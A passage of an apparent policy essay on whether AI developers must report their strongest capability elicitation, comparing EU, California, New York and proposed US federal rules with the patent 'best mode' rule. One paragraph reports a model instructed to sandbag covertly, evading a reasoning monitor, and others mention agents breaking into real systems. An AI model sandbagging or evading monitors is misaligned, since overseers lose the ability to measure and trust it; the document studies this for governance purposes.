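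The item on alternative conditions comes closest to the proposed duty, because it would often reveal an elicitation gap. But a company could satisfy it with a weaker alternative, and none of the six items covers whether the developer knows of a better method. Under another part of the standard, companies say what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong. Heron's maker might answer that it would withdraw its safety claim if any scaffold raised the score above 40. If the company already had the score of 52, that answer would be false on the day it was published. It would also be much easier to challenge than a vague statement about lower bounds.

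McCaslin and colleagues also warn about companies that report results only for models with safeguards in place. Such results can substantially understate a model's capabilities. On the 60-question biology test, more than a quarter of the questions produced a refusal or an evasive answer.

### What the safety frameworks promise

Safety frameworks could fill some of these gaps by committing companies in advance to particular methods. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a quotation and the reasoning for each score. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

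Part of the explanation is that the criteria come from industries with decades of practice. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent. The figure for risk analysis and evaluation was 39 percent, the lowest of the four areas they examined. Companies could improve their governance a good deal by copying one another, but they have less good practice to copy in risk analysis.

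The scores measure written commitments. Stelling and colleagues caution that these may not reflect what companies do, that they checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and that scoring involves judgment. A company with a weak framework could still elicit its models thoroughly. They also found, more usefully for a reporting duty, that frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to determine whether a company has met its commitments. A promise to elicit a model's full capabilities is also hard to check if it specifies no method or minimum effort. European and Californian law now refer to these frameworks, so their wording matters more than it did when they were purely voluntary.

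### A result reported with its conditions

The British AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, is a good model for reporting a dangerous capability. Zero Energy is a simulated company network and the institute's hardest hacking test. Its builders gave it stronger security than earlier networks and did not deliberately include a way in. Both models broke in on every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem.

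The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled and cautions that the results don't show how the models would perform with safeguards on. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

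These conditions let readers adjust the result for their own purposes. Someone worried about stolen weights would keep the assumption that safeguards are off, while a company worried about ordinary users would want to know how well the safeguards work. A company with a good security team could reasonably expect to do better than an unwatched network. At anywhere near $50 a run, cost would deter almost nobody who had access to the model. If the runs are independent, twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

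The news article *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) also reported the conditions, stating in its summary that the safeguards were off. Stating the conditions clearly did not stop the result from getting attention.

Still, this was an easier case than most that a reporting duty would cover. The institute does not sell the models. The two models' successes also depend less on elicitation than GPT-5.6 Sol's failures do, since a different scaffold or a longer run might have turned some of those failures into successes.

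### What readers still can't tell

Heron's maker could meet every STREAM item on elicitation for its score of 14 without mentioning the run that scored 52. Readers of the published cards could not tell this company from one that had run only the first test.

Readers also can't see what the rest of the company knows. OpenAI's testers used Codex, a scaffold the company had developed for customers, for the browser and operating-system attacks. But the card's general statement doesn't show whether the biology testers had equally good tools, or whether another team had found a better prompt.

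Developers themselves share some of this uncertainty. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the questions on which it had sandbagged. The same monitor caught nearly all such questions for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that it sandbags on its own. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch the model if it did try to sandbag covertly.

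## What existing laws and pending bills require

Whether a regulator would learn of Heron's score of 52 depends on where the company does business. The European Union's detailed rules on elicitation are in a voluntary code that companies can use to comply with a binding law. California and New York require companies to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and a bill in the United States Congress would do much the same nationally. The state laws and the bill set no minimum level of elicitation, but they ban some misleading statements. Those bans could apply to a company that publishes a weak result while keeping a stronger one private.

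### How hard European testers must try

The EU's AI Act binds companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. These providers must evaluate their models with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must document adversarial testing. The article doesn't define adequate elicitation, but the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, gives the detail.

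In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool. The Commission has confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, but the Code's own text states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and prove its compliance by other means.

The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba are not on the list, and they had published nothing about elicitation when the Future of Life Institute compared developers.

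Under the main rule, in Appendix 3.2 of the chapter, signatories must test with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", using techniques that minimize both under-elicitation and deception by the model, such as sandbagging. The appendix's examples of these techniques are fine-tuning the model, improving the prompts, and changing the test-time compute, rate limits, scaffold, and tools. The glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology" and places it above best practice, the methods that providers generally accept as best. Heron's first test would clearly not meet this standard.

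The appendix also requires testers to at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario being assessed. If the scenario is a criminal gang attacking a hospital's network, the testers need scaffolds and repeated attempts at least as good as the gang could manage. The company writes these scenarios itself, so it could lower this minimum by assuming a less capable gang, although the state-of-the-art requirement would still apply.

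The other minimum, for legitimate use, requires testers to match the scaffolds and tools that the model is likely to have in real products, including products the company has only planned or considered. Heron's maker could not leave its product team's scaffold untested merely because the product and safety teams work separately. The company would not have to use a research method that nobody intends to put in a product, unless the method were part of the state of the art or within reach of the relevant attackers.

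Other provisions address practical causes of weak elicitation. Appendix 3.4 requires companies to give their testers enough computation for long runs and reruns, access to a helpful-only model if one exists, and engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower scores. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Measure 4.1 requires a company deciding whether a risk is acceptable to include a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation. If Heron had scored 36 against its threshold of 40, the company would have to consider whether better elicitation could add four points.

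The Code accepts a less advanced method if it conclusively rules out the risk, so companies don't have to fine-tune a model that is plainly incapable. Signatories can also skip outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on a set of lightweight benchmarks, so an under-elicited score could help it qualify. But the company must also have no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has materially increased, and Heron's maker would have such grounds once it had seen the 52.

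### What the AI Office receives

Signatories send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Measure 7.3 requires the report to include "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". The report must also explain how the testers elicited the model, compare scores across model versions and evaluation settings, and compare the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when the model is fully elicited.

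This comes close to the proposed duty. Heron's two scores come from the same hacking tasks under different settings, and the difference determines whether the model crosses the company's threshold, so it would be hard to argue that only the 14 was relevant. But the measure covers evaluations the company has run, and doesn't explicitly require it to declare a stronger method that it knows of but hasn't tried. Whether the company must disclose such methods therefore depends on Appendix 3.2.

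The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples would be enough to reveal the weak elicitation in Heron's first test, because every one would show the single line of instruction and the lack of tools. They are less useful for finding occasional errors. If a bug cut off the instructions in 20 of the 100 tasks, five samples drawn at random from different tasks would have a 68 percent chance of including at least one affected task. If the bug affected only five tasks, the chance would fall to 23 percent.

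Measure 7.7 gives the AI Office access to the whole report, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. The company normally has to provide it by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can delay by up to 15 business days and send an interim report first. That report has to justify the decision to proceed, but it doesn't have to include the evaluation details in Measure 7.3. Customers could be using Heron for three weeks before the AI Office sees how the company elicited its capabilities.

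The public sees much less, because Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish a summary of the Model Report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and lets them remove sensitive commercial information. The summary needs only a high-level description of the results. Companies must keep a more detailed internal account of the evaluations for at least ten years after the model's release and give it to the AI Office on request.

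Elicitation methods can improve after a model's release. Measure 7.6 requires a company to update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its safety justification has been materially undermined. The examples include new tools, more computation at the time of use, and developments that "materially improve the state of the art of model evaluation methods". If a new scaffold raised similar models' hacking scores by 30 points, Heron's maker could not keep relying on an old score of 14. A two-point improvement probably wouldn't trigger an update unless the original score was very close to the threshold.

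The measure allows a "reasonable amount of time" for an update but doesn't specify a number of days. Companies must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or the company is about to replace it with a better one. A company can therefore skip the six-month update for an unchanged model even if elicitation has improved. In that case, it must produce a new report only if it judges that its justification no longer holds.

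### European enforcement so far

The duties for these models began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. During that year the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with companies. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, these dialogues remain its first choice. The Commission can now also demand information, test a model itself, require changes that reduce risk, or have a model withdrawn from the market.

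The largest fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. These fines apply to breaches of the Act, so a signatory that ignored Appendix 3.2 would be liable if the Commission concluded that its testing also fell short of Article 55.

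A false answer to the regulator is easier to punish. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a company can be fined for giving the AI Office incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. If the AI Office asked Heron's maker for all its hacking results and received only the 14, it could show that the answer was incomplete without deciding what counts as state-of-the-art elicitation. This also applies to companies that never signed the Code, but it depends on the AI Office asking the right question.

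The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* confirms that this was the first use of the new powers and that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received the requests, but gives the date as September 1.

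The Commission has since focused on incidents in which AI agents broke into real systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes the Commission's further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU, and how the companies changed their risk assessments and security afterward. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, which could make sandbagging harder to detect.

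On December 6 the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations could open that month over agents that hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and three other firms. The investigations could lead the AI Office to examine how well the companies had tested their models. But the investigations' declared subject is what the models did, and no public case has yet shown how the Commission would interpret "state-of-the-art" elicitation.

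The Commission may also struggle to check what companies send it. In an open letter summarized by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argue that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They call on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places further duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Before or when it releases a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It can do this in a system card.

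California's law doesn't specify what the summaries must contain. A developer could report that it tested a model's hacking ability and found it below the threshold, without describing the prompts, tools or number of attempts. The law encourages companies to match or exceed the industry's best disclosure practices but expressly doesn't require them to, so following a standard such as STREAM remains optional.

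SB 53 can still require a particular level of elicitation, because large developers must comply with the safety frameworks they publish. A large developer that firmly committed to eliciting its model's full capabilities and then tested the model only with a one-line prompt would break California law. Companies can reduce this risk by promising less or wording their promises vaguely.

The statute also bars a frontier developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, or about how it manages that risk. The ban doesn't apply to a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", so an honest belief isn't enough if the developer had no reasonable basis for it.

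Suppose Heron's maker writes that the model poses little risk because it solved only 14 tasks. The number is accurate, but the company knows of a result above its own safety threshold, so a court could well find the statement misleading. The company's best defense would be that the second team's training had taught Heron new skills. If its staff had reached that view before publication and written down their reasons, the good-faith exception might protect it. The exception would be harder to invoke if the company had left the result out only because it disliked it.

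A company that never ran the second test would be in a stronger legal position. The exception would probably also cover a claim like Anthropic's 2024 statement that it believed its elicitation gap was small, as long as the belief was reasonable. SB 53 therefore does more to stop companies from concealing results than to make them test thoroughly.

The maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. Developers can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The state's Office of Emergency Services also receives regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. These summaries can also omit how the company elicited the model's capabilities.

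### New York's RAISE Act, before and after the amendment

The RAISE Act that New York's governor signed in December 2025 was much stricter about testing records. It required a large developer to record the specific tests and results used in its safety assessments in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use and for five years afterward.

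This clause would have forced developers to document their elicitation, because nobody can repeat a test without knowing the prompts, the scaffold, the compute limit and the number of attempts. The Act also required a safety protocol that described the testing in detail. The testing had to cover whether someone could make the model more dangerous by modifying it, running it with more computation or combining it with other software. In elicitation terms, these are fine-tuning, test-time compute and scaffolds.

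Even this version did not require developers to report the strongest known elicitation. It required them to keep records of the tests used in an assessment, but not to publish those records. Heron's maker could have kept a perfect record of the first test and argued that the second was another team's experiment, not part of the assessment. An investigator who obtained the record would still have known how weak the first test was.

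When the governor signed the Act, she and the legislature had already agreed to revise it, and the amendment followed in March 2026. It replaced the safety protocol with a published framework and a transparency report closely modeled on California's SB 53. The amendment appears to have dropped the replication clause. The amended duties follow California's, which require developers to summarize their assessments but not to keep records that would let an outsider repeat a test.

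The maximum penalty also fell, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. New York did add an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and the amended law takes effect in January 2027. But the change was a clear loss for reporting on elicitation. Common rules in two large states make compliance cheaper, but keeping a detailed record of a test takes little extra work when the testers already have the code and logs.

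### The FRONTIER Act and a rival bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a national system with three categories of developer. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A very large one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Developers in each larger category have the duties of the smaller ones plus additional duties.

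The bill would require all frontier developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model. The report would have to include information about each catastrophic risk assessment the developer conducted under its safety framework, and the results. This is broader than SB 53, which requires only large developers to summarize their assessments. However, the bill does not require developers to describe their elicitation method. Because it covers only assessments conducted under the framework, Heron's maker could also leave out the second team's work by classifying it as ordinary research.

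A separate clause would bar a developer from "knowingly" making an inaccurate statement in the report, or from conveying "a false impression" about any subject the report must cover. Publishing the 14 alone could convey a false impression of what the company's assessment found, even though the number is correct. The clause has the same exception as California's for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.

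The bill's ban is narrower than California's. It applies only to the transparency report, while SB 53 also covers an interview or a blog post about catastrophic risk. It also requires knowledge, which the Californian text doesn't mention. A prosecutor would have to show that the people responsible for the report, or at least the company, knew about the 52. In a large company, the safety team might not have heard about another team's result.

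Licensed verifiers could find such results. A very large developer would have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. If new information invalidated an earlier favorable finding, the verifier would have seven days to send a supplementary report. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate a finding.

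A competent verifier with this access could search the company's test logs and find Heron's second run. The bill doesn't direct verifiers to look for stronger elicitation. However, the Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for the verifiers' assessments and the developers' frameworks, and could include elicitation in either. Verifiers would also lose their licenses if their methods became obsolete. Developers that are large but not very large would have only an annual audit of whether they followed their own frameworks, and the smallest frontier developers would have neither a verifier nor an audit.

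The bill would let developers redact the public report for reasons similar to those California allows, but they would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Even that copy would not show the elicitation method if the developer had never included it in the report.

Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $1 million per day, so a misleading report that stayed online for 30 days could cost up to $30 million. The U.S. attorney general could sue, and so could state attorneys general who opt into the reporting system. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office adds that violating an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model could cost $10 million a day.

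According to the same summary, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, auditing or incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. If Congress passed the bill as written, California probably could not later require developers to report their strongest elicitation. Supporters of such a requirement would have to get it into the federal text or persuade the Under Secretary to adopt it.

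The last action in LegiScan's entry for the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is its referral to two House committees on July 23, 2026. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. It will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, as Uuk notes, so the next Congress may start from a different draft.

On September 24, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced an alternative, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. It would establish a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. The daily maximum is a quarter of the FRONTIER Act's. A permanent board could be a good place to set and revise elicitation standards if Congress gave it that power.

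### The four regimes compared

The table uses the amended version of the RAISE Act. The European penalties come from the AI Act, since the Code has none.

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Voluntary way to comply with the binding AI Act | In force | Takes effect January 2027 | Bill in committee |
| Must developers use strong elicitation? | Yes | Only if their own framework commits them to it | As in California | Only if their own framework or later regulations require it |
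| Must they describe it? | Yes, with sample inputs and outputs | No, only summarize assessments and results | No, only summarize assessments and results | No, only give information on assessments and results |
| Standard | At least state of the art, matched to likely attackers and expected use | No materially false or misleading statements | Similar to California's | No knowingly false statements or false impressions |
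| Who receives the information? | AI Office in full; the public gets a summary at most | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions; the Under Secretary in full |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day |

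## The best mode rule in United States patent law

None of these four regimes expressly requires a company to report the strongest method it knows. United States patent law has imposed a similar duty on some inventors since 1870, when Congress required people who patented machines to disclose the best way they knew of making them work. Inventors still have the duty, but since 2011 they have faced almost no penalty for ignoring it.

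### The bargain behind a patent

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. In return, the inventor publishes a description of the invention, called the specification. Anyone can learn from it immediately and use the invention freely once the patent expires. The patent also contains claims, numbered statements that define what it covers.

A patent's specification has to enable a person skilled in the field to make and use the invention. An inventor could meet this enablement requirement by describing a working version that nobody would choose to sell. The separate best mode requirement obliges inventors to disclose the best way they know of carrying out the invention.

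In *Is Best Mode the Worst?* (2011), Markham gives the example of a chemist who patents a process for making a drug. The process works without water, but the chemist knows that adding water improves the drug's yield and quality. The enablement requirement alone would let the chemist leave the water out of the patent. Competitors would then start with an inferior process when the patent expired, and the chemist would keep an advantage until somebody else discovered that adding water helps. In *In Memoriam Best Mode* (2012), Petherbridge and Rantanen call this a de facto extension of the patent.

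Vacca (2012), in *Patent Reform and Best Mode*, traces the best mode rule to the first Patent Act, of 1790, which gave accused infringers a defense if a misleading specification did not contain the "whole of the truth". Congress first used the words "best mode" in 1870, when it applied the duty only to machines. The 1952 Act extended the duty to every kind of invention and let courts invalidate a patent if the inventor had not complied.

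### The grommet case

Courts still use the two-step test from *Chemcast Corporation v. Arco Industries Corporation* (1990), a decision by the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases. The case concerned a grommet, a plug that seals a hole in a sheet of metal. Phillip Rubright, Chemcast's founder, had designed it for the carmaker Oldsmobile with a soft base and a harder part that locked it in place. Chemcast sued Arco, Rubright's former employer, for infringing the patent. Arco replied that the patent was invalid because Rubright had concealed the best mode.

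The first step is to ask whether the inventor, when he applied, knew of a way of carrying out the invention that he considered better than any other. This depends entirely on what he believed. If he had no preference, he has nothing to disclose beyond what enablement requires. If he did have one, the second step is to ask whether the specification would enable a skilled person to use the method he preferred. This step is largely objective and depends on what the patent claims and what people in the field already know.

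Rubright clearly had a preferred mode, because he knew of only one. He made the grommet from R-4467, a rigid PVC compound that a supplier called Reynosol had spent 750 hours developing for Chemcast. He wanted the locking part to have a hardness of about 75 on the Shore D scale, which is used for harder materials than the Shore A scale.

The specification recommended a rigid material such as polyurethane or PVC, with a hardness of "70 Shore A or harder". It didn't mention Reynosol, R-4467 or the Shore D figure. People in the field regard Shore A and Shore D materials as different types with different properties, so skilled readers trying to work out what Rubright used "would not even have known where to look", in the Federal Circuit's words.

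Chemcast argued that at least eight other suppliers could have made a satisfactory material. The court answered that this showed only that others could make the grommet, not that they could make the version Rubright preferred. Chemcast also argued that Reynosol treated the formula as a trade secret and sold the compound to nobody else. But Rubright did not know the formula, so he only had to name the supplier and the product. The court noted that if an exclusive supply agreement excused an inventor from disclosing these, any inventor could escape the duty by signing one. Chemcast lost the only claim it had sued on.

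The second step does not require inventors to explain what every skilled reader would do anyway. The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) gives examples in its manual for examiners. In one, from USPTO's *The Best Mode Requirement* (2017), an inventor did not disclose the only method he used to calculate how fast plastic rods stretched. He did not breach the duty, because people in the field would have used the same method. In another, an inventor did not say whether to use a surface treatment that he knew his invention needed to work satisfactorily. He breached the duty even though the treatment was well known, because readers would not have known to apply it.

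### What Glaxo knew and its inventor didn't

In *Glaxo Inc. v. Novopharm Ltd* (1995), which concerned a much more valuable secret, the Federal Circuit found no breach. In April 1980 Derek Crookes, a chemist at Glaxo, made a new crystalline form of ranitidine hydrochloride, the active ingredient in the ulcer drug Zantac. The new form was easier to filter and dry but flowed badly, which made it hard to measure out for tablets. Other Glaxo scientists solved that problem by finding a new way to turn the crystals into granules, and the company wanted to keep their method secret.

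Glaxo's patent officer advised the company not to claim medicines made from the new form, because he feared it would then have to disclose the granulation process as the best mode. After he moved to another job, Glaxo added those claims without disclosing the process.

Novopharm, a generic drug maker, wanted to sell its own version. When Glaxo sued, Novopharm argued that the patent was invalid because Glaxo had concealed the best mode. The trial judge wrote that he would have had to find a violation if he could attribute the knowledge of other Glaxo employees to Crookes. But Crookes said that he had known nothing about the process before the lawsuit and worked in a different department from the people who developed it. The trial judge ruled for Glaxo, and the Federal Circuit agreed, two to one.

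The majority relied on the text of the statute, which requires the best mode "contemplated by the inventor". It reasoned that Congress knew inventors often assign their patents to employers and had still limited the duty to what the inventor knew. The majority also thought that no inventor in a large company could know about all of its research. It concluded that the result would have been the same even if Glaxo had deliberately kept Crookes away from the process.

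Judge Mayer, who had written the *Chemcast* opinion, dissented. He accused the majority of approving "corporate shell games" and warned that employers could now isolate inventors from the research that made their inventions most useful. He would have attributed colleagues' knowledge to the inventor only where the company had set out to conceal the process, since ordinary division of labor might otherwise explain the inventor's ignorance. Mayer also noted that the patent officer had never consulted Crookes while preparing the application, and wondered how Glaxo could have been sure what Crookes knew.

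The majority read the statute more naturally, but Mayer better described what the majority's rule would encourage. Glaxo owned the patent, controlled the application and brought the lawsuit, yet its own knowledge didn't count. The case is a slightly awkward example of evasion, though, because the claims Glaxo sued on covered the crystalline compound and not the medicines made from it, so granulation might have fallen outside the duty anyway. The majority noticed this question but didn't decide it.

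### Proving what an inventor believed

Even when the inventor did know the secret, the challenger had to prove it. A statute presumes that patents are valid, so the challenger needs "clear and convincing evidence" of a violation, according to the Federal Circuit's *United States Gypsum Company v. National Gypsum Company*. That is a higher standard than the "more likely than not" test used in most civil cases. Robinson (2012), in *The America Invents Act and the Best Mode Requirement*, adds that the evidence has to show that this particular inventor had a best mode in mind on the day of the application, not just that an inventor should have known of one.

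Courts often had to decide, years after an inventor filed, what the inventor had known on the filing date. Rubright applied in January 1976, and the Federal Circuit did not settle what he had known then until September 1990. An inventor who had tested several versions without preferring one, or who had never compared them, owed no extra disclosure. The rule therefore gave inventors a reason not to find out which version worked best, or at least not to write it down.

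Courts also disagreed about whether the inventor had to conceal the best mode on purpose. Under the USPTO manual, accidental concealment counts as well as intentional. Markham cites a 2005 decision that held patents invalid without evidence of intent to deceive. But the law firm Klarquist's *Best Mode (Sec. 112(1/a))* records a 2013 ruling by a divided Federal Circuit panel that a violation "requires intentional concealment". The dissenting judge pointed to earlier decisions that conflicted with the ruling.

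The rule also did not require inventors to disclose a better mode they found after filing. The USPTO manual gives the example of a company that developed a better catalyst after filing in Italy but before filing in the United States, and did not have to update its disclosure. However, an inventor who left out the best mode at filing could not fix the application by adding it later.

Inventors also did not have to say which version was best. Markham imagines a patent that lists several hundred similar chemical compounds, one of which works far better than the rest. The inventor has complied by including that compound, even though it could take readers months or years to identify it. The Federal Circuit contrasted Rubright with an inventor who had satisfied the rule even though he mixed his preferred version in with others.

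Lawyers found it hardest to say which details the duty covered. The *Chemcast* opinion discusses a case in which an inventor deliberately kept the formula of a cleaning fluid secret. He had not violated the rule, because his invention did not claim to improve on existing cleaning fluids. Yet Rubright had to disclose a material that his patent did not claim by name. Markham cites a commentator who counted seven standards in the Federal Circuit's decisions up to 2002. Matthew Solomson, who reviewed the case law in 2005, observes that the court itself had conceded that "mode" is "not definable with precision".

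### Enforcement by accused infringers

The patent office can reject an application for leaving out the best mode, but its examiners see only what the applicant sends them. The USPTO manual tells them to assume that the application discloses the best mode unless they have evidence that it does not, and calls a proper rejection on this ground "extremely rare". Markham searched the published decisions of the office's appeal board from 1981 through 2009 and found only six that involved such a rejection. The board reversed the examiner in five and did not rule on the issue in the sixth. The search would have missed any rejection that the applicant accepted or fixed without appealing.

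Enforcement therefore depended on the people patent owners sued. Each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents and testimony from the other before trial, a process called discovery. An accused infringer could use discovery to get laboratory notebooks, internal emails and purchasing records, and compare them with the patent. In the Zantac case, Novopharm received the crucial documents on June 2, 1993, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina's *Glaxo, Inc. v. Novopharm Ltd* (1993). The trial began about two months later, nearly thirteen years after Glaxo first applied for a patent on the new form.

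The accused infringer had a strong incentive to look for a best mode violation, since a successful defense invalidated the claims it was accused of infringing. If the inventor or the company had also deliberately deceived the patent office, a court could find "inequitable conduct" and refuse to enforce the entire patent. Patent Docs' *Best Mode* reports a case in which the Federal Circuit upheld rulings that claims in two patents were invalid for failing the best mode requirement, and that one of the patents was also unenforceable because of inequitable conduct.

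Companies also had other reasons to raise the defense. Even a weak defense could give a challenger access to a rival's secrets, or at least increase the cost of the suit. Markham describes how Dell used it to make a patent owner hand over secret source code. The judge refused the owner's request for protection because the code was relevant to whether a best mode existed.

Companies seldom pursued the defense as far as a ruling, at least in the decisions that Markham could find. He searched reported federal district court patent cases from 2005 through 2009, and compared his results with an earlier study of written validity decisions:

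| | 1989–1996 | 2005–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which a court considered best mode | 45 | 50 |
| Challenges that succeeded | 16 (35.6 percent) | 9 (18 percent) |
| Challenges that failed | 29 | 37 |
| Challenges still undecided | 0 | 4 |

Courts discussed best mode in 50 of the 7,891 patent cases in the search, or about 0.6 percent, and the defense succeeded in roughly one case in 880. These rates understate how much the defense mattered, because many of the 7,891 cases did not concern validity. The search would also have missed patent owners who settled, or never sued, because they knew what discovery would reveal.

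Markham concludes that best mode was not typically a winning defense, particularly compared with others. His figures for the earlier period don't fully support this. Best mode succeeded 35.6 percent of the time, almost as often as lack of enablement (36.1 percent) and obviousness (36.3 percent), two of the ordinary grounds for attacking a patent. The later rate was half as high, but the two studies selected their cases differently, which may explain part of the fall.

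Challengers who proved a violation at trial also often lost on appeal. From 2002 to 2009 the Federal Circuit reviewed six district court findings that an inventor had violated the rule, and reversed five of them. It vacated one finding of no violation but reversed none. In 2002 the court counted only seven times that it or its predecessors had held claims invalid for violating the rule, and Markham found one more.

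These numbers can't show whether the rule worked. If most inventors disclosed their best modes because they feared losing their patents, there would be few violations to litigate, as Markham acknowledges. There would also be few cases if inventors concealed their best modes and nobody found out.

### What Congress kept and what it removed

For two decades, critics had been asking Congress to abolish the rule. A commission that advised the Secretary of Commerce recommended repeal in 1992. In 2004, the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, recommended that Congress remove or significantly change the requirement. According to Markham and Vacca, the Council's report gave three main reasons. Disputes about an inventor's state of mind made discovery expensive. The rule added little to enablement, because inventors didn't have to update their disclosures and courts ignored what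 the inventor's employer knew. The rule also burdened foreign applicants, whose own countries had no similar requirement.

The cost argument was weaker than it sounded. Markham found no evidence from the Council or anyone else linking best mode to higher litigation costs, and supporters of the rule argued that ordinary discovery would cover the same facts anyway. The Council's own report ranked best mode "a distant third" among the issues that raised costs, behind two others that also depended on what people knew or intended.

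Congress could have fixed weak disclosure by strengthening the duty, for example by requiring inventors to update the best mode until the patent issued, or by taking into account what the employer knew. The requirement was unfamiliar to foreign applicants, but the Council was wrong that it had no counterpart abroad. Markham cites a survey that found a best mode requirement in at least 24 countries as of 2005, including Canada, India and Brazil.

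Interest groups split roughly between those that expected to own patents and those that expected to defend against them in court. Eli Lilly, General Electric and 3M wanted to abolish the rule. Makers of generic drugs, Dell and the University of California wanted to keep it. A House bill in 2005 would have abolished the duty, and a Senate bill the next year did not mention it. In 2007 the House passed a compromise that kept the duty but removed the defense. A similar amendment failed in the Senate Judiciary Committee by ten votes to nine.

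The compromise became law in section 15 of the America Invents Act, which President Obama signed on September 16, 2011. The section keeps the statutory duty to disclose the best mode but provides that failure to do so "shall not be a basis" for canceling a patent claim or holding it "invalid or otherwise unenforceable".

| | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors must disclose the best mode they know | Yes | Yes |
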